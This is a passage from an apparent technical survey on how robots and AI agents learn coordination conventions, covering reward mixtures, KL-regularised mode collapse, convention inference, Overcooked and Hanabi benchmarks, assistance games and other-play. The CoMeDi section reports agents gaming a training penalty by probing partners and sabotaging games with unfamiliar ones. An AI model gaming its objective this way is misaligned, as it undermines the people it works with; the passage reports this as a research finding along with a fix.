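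These savings concern the choice of questions. Myers and colleagues tested the mixture itself against a simple single-reward baseline built from people's top choices, comparing the average log-probability each model gave to new rankings. On LunarLander, the mixture scored −5.91 and the baseline −8.23. If these are natural logarithms, giving all 720 possible orders equal probability would score −6.58, so the baseline did worse than random guessing. On the banana task, the mixture scored −4.70 and the baseline −5.21, but the difference was not statistically significant.

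The designers must choose M in advance, but an overestimate may do little harm. In a simulation with five true reward functions, learners that assumed five or seven predicted best, and only the learner that assumed one did significantly worse. The simulation used rankings of six items, for which the condition above covers only two reward functions.

### Several rewards, or one reward with several peaks

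In both user studies, the modes represented different goals. The participants had different instructions or different views about shelves. The worker at the bench has one goal, a successful handover, and two equally good ways to achieve it. A mixture of rewards describes this badly:

| Joint outcome | Mixture, reward A | Mixture, reward B | One reward with two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
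| Both go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| They go to different sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner can go wrong when it infers which reward a particular person has. Suppose it starts with equal probability on rewards A and B and assumes a softmax temperature of 0.25, so that a person with either reward picks their favoured side 98% of the time. An indifferent worker, forced to choose between the two successful handovers, clicks "right" at random. The learner then assigns 98% probability to reward B, under which a handover on the left is as bad as a dropped tool. If a crate later blocks the right side, the robot has little reason to try the left.

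The choice of features can cause a learner to make this mistake. The features for the banana task include a yes-or-no entry for each shelf, so a single weighted sum can give two shelves the same score. In the handover, features that describe each arm separately can't give the two matches equal scores that are higher than those of the mismatches. Let x be the person's side and y the robot's, each −1 for left and +1 for right. Under a weighted sum ax + by, the scores of the two matches add up to zero, and so do the scores of the two mismatches, so the matches can't both score higher than both mismatches. Adding the product xy as a feature solves this because xy is 1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch.

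Suppose a learner without that feature is trained only on people's first choices among the four joint outcomes. A worker who is indifferent between the two sides chooses "both left" half the time and "both right" the other half. The learner can fit these choices with two reward functions, one for each side, and will wrongly infer two kinds of worker. The error shows up in full rankings, because the worker ranks both successful handovers above both failures, while the learner's mixture predicts that one success will be ranked first and the other last.

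A single reward with tied peaks is also more compact than a mixture. For example, Hu and Sadigh's game of numbers and balls has 120 equally good codes, and a reward for picking up the right ball covers all of them. A mixture with one component per code would need 120 components, and the condition above would require rankings of twelve items.

### Whether the modes survive training

Before a robot can act on a reward model, its designers have to train a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each behaviour. A mode can disappear at this stage even if the reward model is perfect. Developers of language models commonly start from an existing policy π₀ and look for the policy π that maximises

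J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(Z π*(y)/π₀(y)). Putting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

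J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. For any two behaviours a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

When the rewards are exactly equal, the exponential is 1, so the ratio stays at its starting value for any β. A robot that starts with a 50/50 split between right and left keeps that split, as does one that starts at 90/10.

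Near-ties are much less stable. Starting from 50/50, a small error in favour of the right produces these probabilities of going right:

| Error in the reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |

An error of 0.2 is easy to make. When ten indifferent workers split seven to three by chance, the reward gap was log(7/3), or about 0.85. At β = 0.1, that gap turns even odds into (7/3)¹⁰, nearly 4,800 to 1.

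*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that under common settings the optimal policy has a single peak, so a training algorithm that finds one is working correctly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but treats it as protection against collapse, because every behaviour keeps some probability. That probability can be very small, though. In the bottom right cell of the table, the left side has a probability of about two in a billion.

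Errors between equally good answers may also consistently lean in one direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour answers that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. If the robot starts at 90/10 and the more common side gets an undeserved bonus of 0.1, the optimum at β = 0.1 is 96/4. The paper also cautions that collapse is not guaranteed and that some models produce more variety than their target.

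The starting ratio can also be very uneven. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts required a uniformly random choice, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. Preserving the ratio of such a starting policy would not preserve much variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) propose correcting this by adding a bonus to good behaviours that are rare under π₀. In the 90/10 case at β = 0.1, the rarer side needs a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, for the optimum to become 50/50. Designers still have to decide which behaviours count as good.

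### What happens to exact ties without the penalty

Some developers drop the KL penalty and train on reward alone. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. Every policy that gives only valid answers gets the maximum reward, whether it repeats one answer or uses them all. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that each of these policies is a stationary point, where the reward provides no signal to change the policy. The path that training takes then determines which of these policies the model ends up with.

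Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this path inevitably leads to collapse. For a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient of expected reward, they show that

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its advantage, its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes are exactly tied, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes a(pᵢ − pⱼ). The more common outcome therefore pulls ahead while a is positive, which means while the policy still sometimes produces something worse. If the two outcomes are equally probable, nothing in this equation separates them, although any small difference grows. If failures disappear completely, a is zero and the ratio stops changing.

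Suppose a robot initially completes 30% of handovers on the left and 20% on the right, and fails the rest. The left therefore starts with 60% of the successes. Solving the equations shows that its share reaches 83% when failures have fallen to 1%, and 93% at 0.1%. In theory, it keeps rising towards 100%, but more and more slowly. Sinha and colleagues say a KL penalty only softens this collapse, but the derivation above shows that, for exact ties, the penalty restores the starting ratio of left to right, provided the policy can represent the optimum and training reaches it.

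The result also depends on the algorithm. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) compares how three methods for training language models treat equally correct answers. STaR, which retrains a model on its own successes, converges on one of them. Direct preference optimisation evens out their probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, leaves their ratio unchanged on average, but random sampling makes it drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likens this to genetic drift. The noise shrinks with more attempts per task. It also shrinks as one answer approaches certainty, so an answer that has almost vanished is slow to return.

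In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, however, GRPO strongly favored one of two goals that gave the same reward. On a grid, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to the other. The policy found both early in training but ended up going to the one with more paths almost every time. Dividing each outcome's reward by how often it occurred kept visits to the two goals balanced. On tasks with many valid answers, a language model trained with this correction found 44% of them in causal inference, up from 16%, and 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, up from 32%.

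All these analyses treat the outcome as one policy's choice. In a handover, two arms choose without seeing each other, and exact ties then behave differently even with a KL penalty. Suppose a robot trains with a copy of itself, both start at 50/50, and each goes right with probability p. At the optimum, each arm's odds of going right must equal exp((2p − 1)/β). With β = 0.1, p = 0.5 satisfies this, but any small deviation moves training towards one of two other solutions, in which each arm goes right 99.995% of the time or each goes left that often. Because the arms choose independently, they cannot both go left half the time and both go right the other half.

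Dymetman found the same pattern in a toy language model that generates three symbols and succeeds if the first and last match. The model generates the last symbol from the middle one alone, so always using the same symbol is a reliable way to get a match. Nine sequences are valid, but at β = 0.1 the trained model put 97% of its probability on just one, which repeats a single symbol three times.

### The modes as a menu

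This suggests a serious objection to keeping several modes, since a pair that settles on one side at least completes its handovers. A robot that preserves n modes and picks one at random each time again succeeds only 1/n of the time. Methods that restore an even balance between modes push the robot towards this random choice.

The objection applies to a policy that samples from the modes, not to a reward model that stores them, because a separate rule can choose which mode to use. Myers and colleagues trained a separate policy for each reward they learned. Designers could do the same for each peak of a single reward, or train one policy that takes the chosen mode as an input. If a policy uses a hidden variable to select the mode, Datres and colleagues prove that the variable must carry at least log K units of information about the action to reproduce K equally likely modes without error,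 which is one bit for two modes. Strong regularisation of that variable can remove this information and merge the modes.

A menu of modes helps when the robot's partner changes. Suppose the first partner goes right 80% of the time and the next goes left 80% of the time. A robot with only a right-hand mode falls from 80% success to 20%. A robot that samples from both modes equally stays at 50%. A robot that can choose from the menu gets 80% with both partners, as long as it can identify its partner from something other than the reward model.

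## The case for inferring the convention people already follow

When a robot joins a workshop, the people there usually already have a way of passing tools. Suppose twelve workers pass on the right. Switching to the left would require all twelve to change a habit, and they would drop tools while they did so, whereas the robot can start on the right. If the workers don't care which side they use, nobody loses when the robot follows their convention.

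Fitting in is also easier than learning what people want, because the robot doesn't have to separate a worker's preference for one side from their expectations about their partner. It only has to estimate p, the probability that the worker goes right, and the worker's past reaches are direct evidence of that.

### Learning from a partner's past moves

In *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, Boutilier (1996) studied how two artificial agents could learn to coordinate in a game just like the handover. In the simplest learning rule, fictitious play, each agent counts its partner's past moves, treats the frequencies as probabilities and chooses the best response. A Bayesian version starts with a count of one for each side. After the partner goes right once, the counts are 1 for left and 2 for right, so the agent estimates p as 2/3 and goes right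 next time.

A newcomer often knows more than these counts assume, because it knows that the workshop has some convention and that there are only two candidates. Suppose people go right 90% of the time in a right-hand workshop and 10% of the time in a left-hand one. The robot starts with equal probability on each convention and sees one reach to the right. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the right-hand convention become

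(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.1) = 9,

or a probability of 90%. The chance that the next reach is also to the right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.67 from simple counting. A second reach to the right raises the odds to 81 to 1, while a reach to the left brings them back to even. After r reaches to the right and l to the left, the odds are 9^(r − l).

If the robot always follows the likelier convention, it succeeds in 50% of first handovers, 82% of second and third ones, and 88% of fourth ones. Its success rate then approaches 90%, the limit set by the workers' consistency. A mistaken starting assumption does little harm. If the robot starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the left-hand convention, a single reach to the right reverses those odds.

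Boutilier was mainly interested in cases where actions sometimes go wrong and an agent sees only where its partner ends up. If an arm reaches the intended side 90% of the time, an agent that sees its partner's arm on the right can add 0.9 to the count for right and 0.1 to the count for left.

Boutilier also wanted agents to stop recalculating once they had a convention. After each outcome, the agents discard any optimal joint action that explains the outcome less well than another does. If both arms end up on the left, both agents discard "both go right", even if each had aimed for the right and slipped. The rule works because it uses only what both agents can see. If each agent also used its private knowledge of where it had aimed, the two might settle on different conventions and never reconsider.

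### Adding a few observations to self-play

Larger tasks can have far too many equilibria for a robot to list. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, uses training to search for one that fits the data. Each agent i adjusts its policy πᵢ to maximise

Jᵢ + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s),

where Jᵢ is its expected reward in self-play, the sum runs over observed actions a in situations s, and λ sets the weight of the observations. The reward teaches the agent to do the task, and the observations steer training towards the group's way of doing it.

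Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in three simulated environments. In the first, ten agents drove around a grid, scoring 1 point for each destination reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across 20 runs, self-play produced some groups that kept left and others that kept right. A new agent could learn which side its group used from just 20 observed actions, two per driver, though these were far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone.

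The second environment had a speaker who knew which of three landmarks was the goal and a listener who had to go there. The speaker could use 20 symbols, which allowed 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes with a different symbol for each landmark. Imitation alone was enough to train a speaker, who only had to map three landmarks to three symbols, but it failed badly for listeners, who also had to navigate. Adding a fairly small number of observations to self-play produced good listeners.

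In the third, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or meet at a stag worth 5 points to each. Hunting alone earned nothing, and agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together. New agents given a moderate number of observations from agents that already hunted often learned to hunt too, and scored higher than pairs trained together without observations. Inferring a convention can therefore lead an agent to a better equilibrium than it would find by itself, if the group already uses the better one.

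This benefit depends on the group having a stable equilibrium, as Lerer and Peysakhovich assume. The partners in their experiments were artificial agents that had finished training. Forcing agents to match the data can also create equilibria that the original game lacks. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that chooses the same. If the designers force one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none gains by switching. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing λ to zero during training to prevent this, although a constant λ worked in their experiments.

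### Separating the task from the partner

In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) designed an agent that keeps what it has learned about the task and relearns only the conventions of each new partner. They reason that if many partners take the same action in some situation, that action is probably much better than the alternatives, so a new partner will probably take it too. If partners act differently and each does well, the task leaves the choice open. For example, workers in every shop might offer a chisel handle first, while some shops pass it on the left and others on the right. A robot moving to a new shop would then treat the grip as part of the task and relearn only the side, which is a convention.

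The agent has one task module g, which it uses with everyone, and a separate partner module hᵢ for each partner i. Its policy with partner i is

πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z) / Zᵢ,

where z is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. During training, an extra term pulls g towards the average of the agent's policies across partners. Where every partner calls for the same response, g puts nearly all its weight on that response, and the agent can use it immediately with somebody new. Where half the partners call for one response and half for another, g splits its weight between the two. If a bench has ten slots but workshops use only two of them, the agent tries those two with a new partner and ignores the other eight.

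Agents trained with the extra term adapted to new partners better than the alternatives did, both in a game where players try to choose matching options and in a block-arranging task where only one player can see the target pattern. In the matching game, this held with artificial partners and with partners simulated from people's recorded choices.

Those choices came from 23 pairs of people, who sat in separate rooms and tried to pick the same option. On problems with two equally good options, they often failed at the first attempt. After five tries at each problem, they moved on to a new set. They did much better at the first attempt when the two good options were the same as in an earlier problem than when they were new. People carry conventions from one task to the next, so what a robot learns about a partner in one task may be useful in others.

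Agreement between partners is only good evidence that the task requires something if they could have settled on different conventions. Suppose five workshops each chose at random whether to pass on the left or the right. All five would choose the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. But five workers from a single workshop would almost always agree. A robot that has met only those five could wrongly conclude that the task requires passing on the right, so it should count independent groups rather than people.

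Variation can mislead too, because workers may use different sides for comfort. Watching each worker with a partner from another shop would again help separate habit from personal preference.

### Trials with people in Overcooked

Much of the evidence with human partners comes from Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together. In the simplified version researchers use, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. The kitchens are small, so players have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

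Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, created this version and collected about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network to imitate the players, then trained an agent to work well with that network. Unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich, they didn't assume that people play an equilibrium, since people in a kitchen make mistakes and may not have settled on a plan.

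Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model outscored agents trained only with other agents, and in the other two it roughly matched the best of them. One kitchen, Coordination Ring, is a loop in which players collide if they go in opposite directions. Carroll and colleagues observed that people had no preference between clockwise and anticlockwise, but agents from self-play usually kept to one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to adapt to the person's direction when it carried onions, but stuck to the shorter route when it carried a dish to collect soup.

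The quality of the human model matters. In the two kitchens with no clear advantage, the imitation matched people poorly. In simulations, an agent that planned with a model of half the players sometimes got stuck in loops when paired with a model of the other half. Training one model on all players is also risky when they follow different conventions. If half circulate clockwise and half anticlockwise, a model that ignores the recent past may predict each direction half the time, even though no player keeps changing direction. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning several human models and choosing the most likely one during play, which would amount to the Bayesian update above with richer hypotheses.

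Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, prepared an agent for several conventions without human data. Their algorithm, CoMeDi, trains conventions one at a time, rewarding each new convention for working well with itself and penalising it for working well with the most compatible earlier one. Two routes through a kitchen that don't interfere with each other therefore count as the same convention, even though the players move differently.

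Agents can learn to exploit the penalty. An agent can put a plate somewhere odd at the start, check whether its partner responds as a copy of itself would, and sabotage the game if not. It then appears to follow a new convention when it is only refusing to cooperate. To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues also start some training from positions reached with a random mix of familiar and unfamiliar partners, and reward the agent for cooperating from there. In a simple balance-beam game, agents trained without this step deliberately left the beam in 16% of games with an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained with the step at a moderate weight did not, and they still scored perfectly with their own partners.

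Sarkar and colleagues used eight such conventions to train a single agent for Coordination Ring and tested it with 25 people. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for an agent trained by plain self-play and 3.25 for an expert human partner. Its lead over the expert was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, the one plain self-play had found, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. People didn't stick to one convention, and an agent that knew only one did poorly when they departed from it. Three of the eight conventions matched almost nothing that people did, so generating conventions without human data wastes some effort on ones people don't use. The final agent also chose its actions from the current state of the kitchen, without learning about its partner over time.

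### Hanabi and the amount of data needed

Hanabi is a harder test because much of its difficulty lies in communication. Players try to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They can't see their own cards, so they rely on a limited supply of hints. Each hint identifies the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. A perfect score is 25, and in the version discussed here a third mistake ends the game with a score of 0. A newcomer also has to know the extra meanings that experienced players give to hints.

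*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces AH2AC2, a benchmark based on more than 147,000 games from a public website. The players all used the H-group conventions, a collection of techniques that people learn and combine in different ways. The researchers trained artificial stand-ins for human players on all these games. They kept the stand-ins and most of the data private, but released about 3,000 games for other developers to learn from. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent can fit in when a convention certainly exists but data about it are limited.

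The main results, in average points per game with the stand-ins, were:

| Method | Human games used (two-player / three-player) | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 1,858 / 1,221 | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Training with an imitation model as partner | 1,858 / 1,221 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Training with an imitation model as partner | 101,096 / 46,525 | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |

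The second and third rows show results for Carroll and colleagues' approach. With all the data, it came close to the 22.76 points that the two-player stand-ins scored with partners of the same kind. With the small sample, it did worse than off-belief learning, a method that avoids arbitrary conventions and uses no human data. An approach similar to Lerer and Peysakhovich's combined self-play with a penalty for departing from an imitation model. It scored only 12.76 with the small two-player sample.

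Twenty observed actions were enough for traffic because the drivers had only two conventions to choose between, so their data had to supply about one bit of information. In Hanabi, 1,858 whole games were too few because conventions give meanings to hints in a huge number of situations, many of which rarely occur. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how many separate choices a convention contains. A robot that has quickly learned which side of the bench to use may still need much longer to learn what a worker's gestures mean.

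A written description can replace some of this data. Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, without training on Hanabi. Adding an explanation of the H-group conventions to its instructions raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91 but made little difference with three players. These tests used only 100 games each.

The benchmark may favour inference in two ways. First, the agent with the full dataset learned from the same games as the stand-ins it is tested with. Second, the stand-ins can respond to a partner's earlier moves within a game but don't keep learning from one game to the next, so only the newcomer trains to fit its partners. Dizdarević and colleagues leave tests of the stand-ins against human players to future work.

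### When both sides are adapting

Inference works less well when there is no convention yet. If a new worker and a new robot start work together at a new bench, neither has past behaviour to learn from, so whether they coordinate on their first attempt is a matter of chance.

Learning can even make things worse after a first miss. Suppose the worker goes left, the robot goes right, and both use Boutilier's counting rule. The worker now expects the robot on the right and the robot expects the worker on the left, so both switch and miss again. Their counts are then even, and they choose at random once more. If E is the expected number of misses before the first match, then

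E = ½ × (2 + E), which gives E = 2.

If both had ignored the past and flipped a coin each time, they would have missed only once on average. If the worker had kept to one side while the robot adapted, the average would have been half a miss.

The problem can be worse when neither agent can be sure what the other intended. In Boutilier's Bayesian model with unreliable arms, a pair that fails to coordinate at first can keep failing because both agents switch actions at the same time, until an arm slips and breaks the pattern. More reliable arms therefore make coordination slower. Letting the agents choose at random when two actions look almost equally good helps somewhat.

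The robot and the person can avoid repeatedly adjusting to each other if only one of them adapts, and the case for inference gives that role to the robot. But people may adapt too. Carroll and colleagues noticed that players learned to anticipate the habits of self-play agents, such as insisting on a particular route. They suggest this is one reason the agent trained with a human model had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. That agent had trained with a human model that didn't adapt, so it had never learned to take advantage of a partner who did.

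People also adapt to the robot, which makes it harder to tell what convention they followed before. If a robot has passed tools on the right all week, the worker may be reaching to the right in response. Treating this habit as an established convention does no harm while the two keep working together, but the robot may then move to another bench and treat its own accidental choice as the custom of the whole shop.

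### Assistance games

Assistance games treat the person's learning problem and the robot's together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. Each observes the other's actions, so the human can teach while working and the robot can learn while helping.

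In one example, the human makes two items and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.48 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who just maximises the value of their own two items makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 more staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. The human could instead make one of each, giving up a little value at first to help the robot choose better. If the robot responds to this signal with 50 of each, the total is 51.

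Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to compute a pair of policies that maximises expected reward. They acknowledge that this doesn't solve the practical problem, because the optimal pair is the best the human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Designers can install the robot's policy but can't make a person follow the matching one. If several optimal pairs exist, the human and robot may also choose policies from different pairs that don't work together, a difficulty the paper leaves to future work. For example, if the human signalled with three unmarked buttons instead of items, there would be 3! = 6 equally good ways to match the buttons to the robot's three options.

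In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave efficient algorithms with which the two sides can learn to coordinate over T rounds. In each round the human sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, responds, and then sees the reward. The paper measures success by assistance regret:

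α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned).

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most over all T rounds. Setting α to 1 would compare the learners with the full reward of that pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and prove that the average regret per round falls to zero or below, so in the long run the two sides earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

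They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game. The button example shows why. With k buttons, the assistant can give at most k different responses, so the best pair uses the k responses that together satisfy as many preferences as possible. Finding those responses is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best result is intractable. This limit concerns large, difficult games. In a two-sided handover, anyone can find the best pairs by inspection, and the only difficulty is coordinating on one of them.

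To deal with coordination, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues imagine a planner that chooses policies for both sides. The human runs the planner and follows its human half, while the assistant learns from experience how to respond to each human action. They prove that

assistance regret ≤ planner's regret + assistant's tracking regret + δT.

The planner's regret is what the pair would lose even if the assistant followed the plan perfectly. The tracking regret is what the assistant loses while catching up with changes of plan, and it grows with the number of changes. The last term allows for a small probability δ that the planner changes its plan more often than expected. The design therefore needs a human policy that changes rarely, roughly √T times in T rounds, and an assistant that adapts quickly. The same division of roles reduced the expected misses at the bench from two to a half.

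Learning can still be slow. The bound on regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the bound on average regret per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). Halving that average bound takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The result only partly closes the gap from 2016. The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it receives, but the human still has to follow a prescribed algorithm. People may in fact change their habits as rarely as the design requires, but the proof doesn't cover a person who changes them for other reasons or tries to adapt to the assistant at the same time. The proof also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if preferences can change in response to play, the regret against the full reward of the best pair must grow in proportion to T in some games.

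The bound on regret grows more slowly, as about √T, if the human can announce each change of plan with a coded sequence of actions. Halving the bound on average regret then takes only four times as many rounds. But the human and the assistant must agree on the code before the first round. The code is itself a convention, and the assistant can't infer it from past behaviour because nobody has used it yet.

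## The case for avoiding arbitrary conventions

A robot can infer a convention only from past behaviour, and it has none to learn from when it first meets a stranger. It can instead avoid strategies that depend on shared history and rely only on choices that the stranger could also work out from the problem itself.

Avoiding arbitrary conventions can mean choosing an option that familiar partners would never use. Suppose the workbench has a single tray in the middle. Leaving a tool in the tray takes slightly longer than passing it by hand, so workers who know each other pass tools by hand. But passing by hand requires a choice between left and right, and using the tray doesn't. Two strangers who both reason this way will both use the tray.

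### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce this argument to a game with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. They earn the lever's payoff if they pull the same one, and nothing otherwise. The players share no names or positions for the levers, so they can tell the levers apart only by payoff. If all ten levers have a payoff of 1, this is the same problem as the handover with ten slots, and players who pick at random earn 0.1 on average.

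Now suppose one of the levers pays 0.9 instead. If both players pick at random among the nine levers that pay 1, they earn 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 every time.

The odd lever can be the better choice even if the stranger probably won't pull it. Let q be the probability that the stranger pulls it, and assume the stranger otherwise picks at random among the other nine. The odd lever is then worth 0.9q on average, and any other lever is worth (1 − q)/9. The odd lever is better whenever q is above 1/9.1, or about 11%.

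Self-play leads agents away from this solution. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents settled on one of the nine better levers. They received a reward of 1 every time with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs.

The argument assumes that both players see the same payoffs. At the bench, a person may not notice that the tray is slower, or may find it faster. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) studies agents with different, inaccurate pictures of the same game. In a repeated lever game, some pairs trained for this situation still failed to match by the last round. Agents trained with an extended version of the method almost always matched by then.

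### Training under random relabelling

Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, trains agents to find choices like the odd lever. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its situations, actions and observations without changing the rules or rewards. Swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping either of them with the odd lever changes the rewards.

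Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when the two agents follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play instead maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry picked at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, the training program gives each agent its own shuffled labels in every episode. An agent that always pulls "lever three" then finds that its partner, following the same rule, usually pulls a different lever. The odd lever is the only one that shuffling leaves in place. If both agents pull it with probability q, they earn 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9 on average, which is highest when q = 1.

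In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways. Hu and colleagues trained agents with several network designs. Plain self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable raised the cross-play score further, to 22.07.

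Relabelling colours doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so shuffling them doesn't disrupt it, but a stranger couldn't guess it.

### Ties that relabelling cannot break

Hu and colleagues argued informally that other-play is the best method two developers can agree on if they don't share labels. Treutlein and colleagues made this claim precise and found that it is false. In their label-free coordination game, each developer receives the same problem with randomly shuffled labels, trains a team on it and keeps one agent from the team. The developers' score depends on how well these agents work together.

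Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. A match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1. After the first round, each player sees what the other chose. The players have no way to coordinate in the first round, so they earn 0 on average. If they happen to match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they miss, they have to choose at random again. Either plan therefore earns

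0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

If one player plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, they earn −0.5 on average. The two plans score equally well under other-play, so separate training runs can learn different ones.

Treutlein and colleagues solve this by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains several policies, assigns each a number using a shared function, and keeps the policy with the highest number. In their experiments, this function was a neural network with fixed random weights. They proved that other-play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free game, and their agents' cross-play scores were close to the best possible.

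They then argue that this solution defeats the purpose, because a random tie-breaking function is itself an arbitrary convention and a stranger won't have a copy of it. They suggest that developers should be allowed to share only high-level ideas, such as a preference for simple plans, which might favour repeating a successful choice. But they acknowledge that the line between a high-level idea and an implementation detail is vague.

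Another of their games shows that the best-scoring strategy can be arbitrary. One player has an extra task in the final round, so the two players can be told apart. After a mismatch, the best policies under other-play have one particular player change levers while the other stays put. This prevents both from switching at once, but there is no obvious reason why either player should be the one to switch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random after a mismatch, even though this scores lower.

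### Off-belief learning

Arbitrary conventions can also affect how agents interpret each other's actions. When a Hanabi player hints that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green. If the players have agreed to hint only at playable cards, the partner can also infer that the card is playable. A stranger can rely on the colour but not on this inference.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method that removes such inferences. It starts with a policy π₀, usually random play, and trains a new policy π₁. At each step, π₁ chooses the best action assuming that all past actions came from π₀ and all future actions will come from π₁. A random player acts the same way whatever cards it can see, so its actions reveal nothing about hidden cards beyond what the rules guarantee.

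In games where players take turns, this procedure has only one solution for a given π₀. The beliefs about the past are fixed, so the value of each possible final move is too. A softmax turns these values into a single policy for the final move, which fixes the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same policy.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob does not. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the reward, remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which lowers the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob can guess the pet, for a reward of 10 if he is right and -10 if he is wrong, or stop for a reward of 0.5. Pairs trained by self-play use the light and earn 10, but some use "on" for cat and others use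 it for dog, so agents from different training runs earn about 0 on average when they play together.

Under off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so Bob would stop and take 0.5 instead. Alice expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She therefore removes the barrier, and agents from all ten training runs earned 5 when paired with one another.

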